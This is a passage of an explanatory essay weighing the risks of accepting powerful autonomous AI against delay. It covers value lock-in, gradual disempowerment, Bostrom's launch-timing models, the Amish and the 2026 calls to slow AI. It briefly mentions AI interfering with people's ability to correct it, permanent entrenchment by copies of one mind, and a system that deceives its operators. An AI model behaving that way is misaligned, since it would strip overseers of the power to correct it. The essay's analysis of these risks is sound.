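Revising the proxy works only if the machine doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to give it new instructions. The last condition matters most when the neglected good is self-government. A town can ask the machine to replace a lost orchestra, but it can't ask for self-government back once it has lost the power to correct the machine. The woman could easily have changed course at six and four, but at ten and zero she has no say left, and her mistake may have led to lock-in, a state that nobody can reverse for a very long time.

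### A tool instead of a ruler

People could also choose not to give the machine any goal to pursue by itself. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) prefer tools that increase people's autonomy over agents that act for them. A tool might design a malaria vaccine and then do nothing while people decided whether to test it, pay for it and take it. People would not gradually lose their self-government, because no machine would go on pursuing health once the vaccine was ready.

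O'Neill and colleagues also want to replace optimising with satisficing, aiming for enough of something instead of as much as possible. That would help but would not be sufficient. If the woman asked for six units of health and no more, a careless machine might take two of them from her self-government and leave the spare units unused. Six units of health and two of self-government are worth 3.86, less than she started with.

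An AI used as a tool is an alternative to the bargain, in which the AI acts by itself. It could supply most of the medicine. It would be less useful for ending all suffering or keeping everybody equal, since those goals would require somebody to watch and adjust how people live. It would also be slower. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if human committees delayed a vaccine by two years, about 1.2 million people would die of it in the meantime. People could shorten the delay by letting an AI run the laboratories while they kept control over who takes the medicine and who makes the laws.

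Owners can also use tools for whatever they want. A company that cared only about its profits could use one to damage everything else its customers valued, with much the same results as in the example of the ten units.

### Letting communities choose

These remedies are easiest to apply if people want roughly the same things from the machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) thought they never would. He lists dozens of people, including Moses, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Gandhi, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* calls a "constellation of communities". A community may forbid private property, alcohol or machines, as long as its members joined voluntarily and can leave. The state protects everyone from force,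 theft and fraud, and does little else. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick regards this minimal state as a "meta-utopia" worth striving for.

Nozick wanted to let people try many ways of living, abandon those that disappointed them and copy those that worked, because he did not think anyone could design the best communities in advance. Popper's objection has much less force here, since nobody needs a blueprint for everyone's life. Berlin's conflicts also become easier to live with, since goods that people cannot combine in one community can exist in different ones. Machiavelli's Romans and Christians could live in neighbouring communities, provided someone stopped the Romans from invading. Under this framework, some communities might let the AI run everything, while others might use it only for medicine or refuse it altogether.

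Jonathan Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, objects that for many people who are old, sick or poor, a minimal state with a free market would be closer to a nightmare than a dream. An AI that gave everybody medicine and an income would answer much of this objection. But Nozick's state may not tax people to pay for such things, so this works only if the owners of the machines are generous or the framework does more than Nozick allowed.

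### The Amish as a test

The Amish of North America have lived for generations beside a richer society and often decline its technology. They are Christians of mostly Swiss and German descent and number more than 400,000. Each church district, usually 20 to 40 families, has its own rules, and its members consider whether a new device would weaken their life together. Many districts forbid telephones in the house but allow one in a shed nearby. Most Amish accept modern medicine. In Pennsylvania they hold auctions to support the Clinic for Special Children, which treats inherited disorders that are unusually common among them.

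The Amish use much of the medicine that a technological society offers without adopting the way of life that produced it. This is some evidence that people can have better health and still control how their community lives. But the Amish are a minority who rely on others to train doctors and build gene sequencers, and if everybody lived as they do, there would be no such doctors or machines to use.

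About 85% of Amish children join the church as adults, though the proportion varies between groups. Teenagers get some freedom to see the outside world before they decide on baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Those who leave before baptism can normally keep in touch with their families, but anyone who leaves afterwards has broken a vow and may be shunned by their church, which can mean their parents won't eat at the same table as them.

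It is hard to know how much these figures prove. Many people presumably stay because they value their faith and their families. But leaving is difficult for somebody with little schooling and few friends outside. In a study of an Indiana settlement, the sociologist Thomas Meyers found that people who had gone to Amish schools were less likely to leave than those who had gone to state schools. Still, the stricter groups tend to keep more of their children than the more permissive ones, so the comforts of the outside world evidently don't draw everyone away. If an AI offered a home and an education to everyone who left, it would be easier to tell who really wanted to stay.

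Besides giving up cars and televisions, the Amish usually leave school at about 14, so they cannot become doctors or engineers without leaving the community. Women cannot become ministers. A baptised adult may reasonably accept these limits, much as a nun accepts hers, but her children have not accepted them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force Amish parents to send their children to school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children in the case had testified about her own wishes. He thought an Amish child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer".

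Nozick wrote that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but he recognised that their home community might think it important that they not learn this.

Under the bargain, parents could be deciding whether their children live, not just how they are schooled. In 2013, an Ohio appeals court allowed a guardian to make medical decisions for a ten-year-old Amish girl with cancer, whose parents had stopped her chemotherapy. They said she had begged them to because it made her so ill. The family went away to avoid the treatment, and the guardian eventually gave up. If the AI offered a certain and painless cure, parents who refused it for their child would be much harder to defend. A treatment for ageing is different, because it could wait until the child was old enough to choose. A fair framework might therefore require that every child be cured of disease and taught about other ways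 of living, but leave the decision about ageing to adults. Communities under these rules would be less varied than Nozick hoped, but their members would have more choice about belonging to them.

### Can anyone really stay out?

The main objection to the framework is that other people's choices can make abstaining impractical. Once most families had bought cars, shops moved to the edge of town and bus companies cut their services, so people who had never wanted a car came to need one. Nobody forced them to buy one, but they could no longer live the way they preferred.

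The Amish have faced this kind of pressure. In the late 1960s, the companies that bought milk from farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, began to require refrigerated tanks. Amish farmers would have lost their buyers without them, so their church leaders accepted tanks with diesel-powered cooling but refused Sunday collections. High land prices have since helped push most of the county's Amish men out of farming. The Amish have kept their communities by adapting and by making things outsiders want to buy.

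Advanced AI could make this pressure much stronger. O'Neill and colleagues argue that competition, profit and speed already drive its development. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competition to push people out of companies and governments. The same pressure threatens the proposal to build only tools. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would tend to replace tools, because waiting for a human to approve every step takes time and money.

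The Amish can stay out of this contest partly because they do not compete with the United States for power. The American military defends them, and American courts have protected their schools. If machines made better furniture for free, Amish carpenters could still make chairs for one another. But their families would need land, and anyone with a more profitable use for it could outbid them.

People can limit competition when they agree to. Laws against child labour protect employers who would rather not hire children from being undercut by rivals who would. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave similar protection to countries willing to give up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Both depend on someone being able to detect and punish cheating, which may be harder with software than with factories.

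An AI that already governed the world could enforce such limits more reliably than any treaty. It could set land aside for people who wanted nothing to do with it and keep everybody else out. But those people would then be living as they chose only because the AI let them, which Pettit would not count as freedom. Their position would be rather like that of the people on the reservation in *Brave New World*, though presumably with better medical care. To be secure without such a guardian, they would need an agreement with the people who wanted to accept the bargain, and they would have to reach it while those people still needed something from them.

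## Is it better to wait until we know what would be lost?

Even people tempted to accept the bargain have a reason to wait, because nobody knows how much they would lose. A society that refuses this year can still accept next year, but it may be unable to undo an acceptance. Waiting is just as irreversible for the people who die in the meantime, because they can't accept later.

### How one set of values could last

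In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes value lock-in as an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. In ancient China, several schools of thought competed until the Han emperors favoured Confucianism, which then shaped Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years. MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but will set as it cools, and he fears that it will set too soon. If somebody in 1700 had built a machine to enforce the values of the day for ever, slavery would probably still be legal, and our own values may contain mistakes just as serious.

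Rulers of the past could not make their values permanent, partly because they died. General Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and within two years Spaniards voted in their first free election since 1936. *AGI and lock in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, would remove the usual causes of change. Digital minds don't age, and identical copies in many places could correct any corrupted copy. A stored mind that understood what the founders wanted could decide cases that written laws leave unclear, as the founders would have done. Such minds could also replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel. If no rival had comparable power, the institution could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Finnveden and his co-authors claim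 only that this would be technically possible.

This could happen without anyone intending it, as the last stage of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Sahoo (2026) speculates in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that machines built around the values of 2026 might still govern people in 2050 who no longer shared them. A system that ended death would add another risk by keeping its founders alive.

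Some lock-in would be welcome. Few people would object to a ban on slavery that nobody could repeal. Lock-in is dangerous when people make something permanent before they have had a proper chance to find out whether it is a mistake.

No government has lasted anything like a million years, and Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve. This is good evidence that a lock-in would end if it were run by mortals who disagree with one another, but much weaker evidence if it were run by copies of a single mind. A lock-in can also matter without lasting for ever. The American constitution, written in 1787, gave every state the same number of senators and barred any amendment that would take this equality from a state without its consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million.

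*How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from MacAskill's research institute, Forethought, argues that actions today can in principle have predictable effects on the distant future, but accepts that the case for trying depends on finding particular actions that would work. Leaving a decision open seems like one of the safer candidates, since no one has to predict what later generations will want.

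### A mistake that everybody shares

People could also lock in a false belief without giving anybody power over them, if they all relied on the same adviser. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this with a group of people trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person regularly makes a measurement that is accurate on average but contains random errors, and tells an AI what she currently believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and tells them the result. They treat it as independent evidence even though it includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report their increased confidence to the AI, and the process repeats.

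Suppose 100 people consult the AI, and each person and the AI give the other's beliefs a tenth of the weight they give their own. If every person reports one unit of confidence, the AI gains 100 × 0.1 = 10 units. Each person then gains 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit from the AI, so the echo is as strong as the original. If the weights were 0.11, the echo would be 1.21 units and would grow by about a fifth on every round trip. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the growing echo would eventually outweigh them.

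Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if the number of people, multiplied by the two weights, is no more than one. If the product is greater than one, the group is certain to settle on something false. In all 15 of their simulations with a product of 1.1, the group became confident of a wrong answer. The proof does not establish how wrong the group will be, and if its early measurements were good, it might settle very close to the truth. They also note that real people check facts, and that AI systems can learn from sources other than their users.

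They then replaced the numbers with opinions. A language model played 100 people with views on four topics taken from an internet debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that knew only what the 100 had told it. In one run, about the reputation of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the characters began in two camps and held nearly identical views after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the characters how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

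Qiu and colleagues also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after new versions of the model came out, and stayed lower. In some cases the range grew over time instead, perhaps because people found new uses for the AI. The drops don't prove that people's beliefs converged, and a new version may attract different users. Still, they are an early reason to watch for convergence.

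This would matter a great deal to people who accepted the bargain and wanted to know whether they had lost anything. If they asked the machine, and it had learned from a few million contented users that nothing was missing, any agreement between them and the machine might mostly reflect those users' views.

### A pleasant future that falls far short

A lock-in would be less worrying if most possible futures were nearly as good as the best. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays, argues that they probably aren't. One of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), separates the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless (Surviving) from how good the future will be if we do (Flourishing). Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which we survive would on average be worth 10% of the best possible one. The expected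 value of the future is then 8% of the best. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, while making every future in which we survive ideal would raise it to 80%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a low figure because a good future may need many things to go right at once. In one of their models, a future's value is the product of several factors, each between zero and one. With ten factors, a world that scored 0.9 on nine and 0.1 on the last would have less than 4% of the best world's value, though visitors from our time would probably think it wonderful. A world without death or disease could be like this if its low score were for self-government, or for something nobody has thought of yet.

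*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that none of these factors can be negative, although some futures would be worse than nothing. It also points out that with hundreds of factors, an average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the best one's value. Improving the future would then seem astronomically more important than preventing extinction. We should give little weight to a model with such extreme results.

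Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, everybody could have a good life in a world that falls far short of the best possible one. A world that refused the bargain for ever could also fall short, perhaps further, because it would still have cancer and dementia. Their argument therefore counts against making either choice permanent. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, mentions two ways people might reach a very good future even if it is a small target. Society as a whole might come to hold the right moral views and act on them, or those who held them might compromise with everybody else. Either would take time, and people would have to be able to change course afterwards.

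### What a year of waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Even a very capable AI couldn't save all of them at once, but during a long delay many people would die whom it could have saved. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building a machine far more intelligent than people to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

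He begins with a choice between building the machine now and never building it. The world's life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and its median age is a little over 30, so he takes the average person to have 40 years left. He then supposes that the machine would abolish ageing, leaving everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If there is a probability *x* that the machine kills everybody immediately, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years with it and 40 without it. They gain years on average if

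*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The break-even risk of 97% depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If the machine added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% also depends on counting distant years in full. In some of his later models, Bostrom assumes that people value each successive year about 3% less than the one before. At that rate, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

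Critics of the bargain expect later life to be worse in some important way. The paper's formula can account for such a loss, though the following example isn't in the paper. Suppose people lose so much that each later year is worth only a tenth of a present one. The 1,400 years would still count as 140, compared with 40 without the machine, so people would do better with the machine at any risk below 71%. They should refuse a perfectly safe machine only if later years were worth less than a thirty-fifth of present ones.

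A woman might think that no number of extra years could make up for losing self-government. This calculation can neither express nor refute her view, because it assumes that enough later years would make up for the loss as long as each is worth something. She could give those years a value of zero, but that would mean life under the machine was no better than being dead, which she need not believe. Discounting would let her refuse, since the 140 years would shrink to about three against eighteen, but only because she cared less about the distant future, which isn't her reason for refusing.

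### Why Bostrom favours a late pause

People also have the option of building the machine later, when it may be safer. In Bostrom's first model of timing, people die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400 a year). The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research progresses. The wait that gives people the most years on average is

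*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. In the table, a risk that falls by 10% a year goes from 50% to 45%, and then to 40.5%.

| Risk if people launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
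| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| Launch once the risk is down to | 69% | 19% | 3% |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the number of people it saves from a failed launch exceeds the number who die of ordinary causes during the wait but would have survived the launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the two numbers become equal when the risk reaches 19%, with each at about 2% of the population a year. A long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls very fast and nearly useless if it falls very slowly. This is why launching can be better than waiting even at a risk of 69%, when about two launches in three would end in extinction.

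In Bostrom's fuller models, discounting the future usually favours a longer wait, because the risk of dying soon then counts for more than distant centuries of life. If life after the launch would be much better, people should launch sooner. If each extra year matters less to someone who already has many, as most people seem to feel, they should be more careful. Even with these changes, very long delays are not usually best.

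The timing of the pause matters more. Bostrom expects safety research to progress at a moderate rate until the machine exists, because researchers can't study it before then. Once they have it, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then slower gains as the easier problems run out. A month's delay at that point would therefore improve safety much more than a month's delay today. In many of his scenarios, the best policy, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

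Testing would make the pause more useful. Bostrom models researchers who don't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails such a test 30% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but a run of failures is a strong warning. The researchers do better if they use the results to decide when to launch than if they fix a date in advance.

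The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with heart disease may not live through a ten-year pause, while a healthy student probably will. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A medical breakthrough would favour a later one. He suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait fifty years and lose fewer lives than a ten-year wait would today. Medicines designed with an AI tool might therefore make it safer to postpone the autonomous system.

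Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do harm. Research might move to secret or military projects, enforcement might require a dangerously powerful authority, and a temporary ban might become permanent. The last two would themselves be forms of lock-in. He says his analysis does not, by itself, support any particular policy.

### Whose lives count, and who gets asked

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. His earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argued that if future generations count too, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences, is dismayed by the change of focus. He thinks the restriction gives Bostrom deniability, because Bostrom can answer anyone who objects to the reckless conclusion by saying that he was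 only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, where readers made similar complaints and he replied to some of them. He said he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a better one, and that philosophers often work out the implications of views they don't fully hold. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. Both points are reasonable, but the second describes how governments behave and does little to justify ignoring future people altogether. Most people who care mainly about their own families would still be horrified by human extinction.

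One reader programmed the first timing model to find out how much difference a little concern for the future would make. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who cared only about their own life expectancy would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would halve to 16%. Bostrom's short delays therefore depend heavily on excluding everyone who isn't yet born.

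Another reader cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the fraction of people whom the launch would kill. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everybody dies is therefore equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. The reader argued that the first is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the model is meant to show when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people and allowing a technology to develop, and pointed out that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. This is a fair defence of the model, but in making it Bostrom concedes that an increase in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

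Häggström also objects that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that if you asked an ordinary person what risk of an AI apocalypse she would accept to live to a thousand, she would think you had lost your mind. The surveys on life extension support him only in part, since Americans were much keener on living to 120 if guaranteed good health. A reader on the forum listed other preferences the calculation omits, including the wish to live in a world one understands. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He had discussed their concern for their children, but thought their concern for their parents might roughly cancel it out, because the old would benefit from an earlier launch. Nothing similar cancels out the wish to understand one's world, which the bargain might frustrate permanently.

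Häggström's most important complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have risky surgery, but a company that launched a superintelligence would impose its risks on everybody. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This seems a minimum for a decision that nobody could reverse. But a vote to wait would also impose a burden on people who had not agreed to it, and the dying would be a minority in any such vote.

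### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Leo XIV presented in May 2026, urges governments, companies and individuals to slow the development of AI and keep it under ethical and political control. He calls prudence in adopting AI an "exercise of responsible care for the human family". He wants time to govern the technology but doesn't ask anyone to give up the medicine. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, he fears that AI will deepen inequality, concentrate power and weaken human relationships and critical thinking.

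Amodei, whose essay supplied the hopeful half of the bargain, also came to want AI development to slow down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", where he wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

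Häggström had accused Amodei of pressing ahead at full speed without the public's consent. The new proposals address only part of this charge, since evaluators can examine a company's work without asking the public whether it wants the result. Amodei has a commercial reason to prefer a slowdown that also binds his competitors, although that doesn't make it a bad idea.

How much people would learn from a slower pace depends on what they want to know. They might find out within a few months of using a finished system that it deceives its operators, but it might take thirty years to find out whether children who grew up with it would still learn to look after their parents. In Bostrom's model, such slow learning is a reason to launch at once, because people go on dying while almost nothing improves. But he treats the launch as a single event. If people could introduce the medicine first and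 let only some communities rely on the system for more than that, they could learn about the losses without making the sick wait for cures. This would work only if the communities that went first could still turn back.
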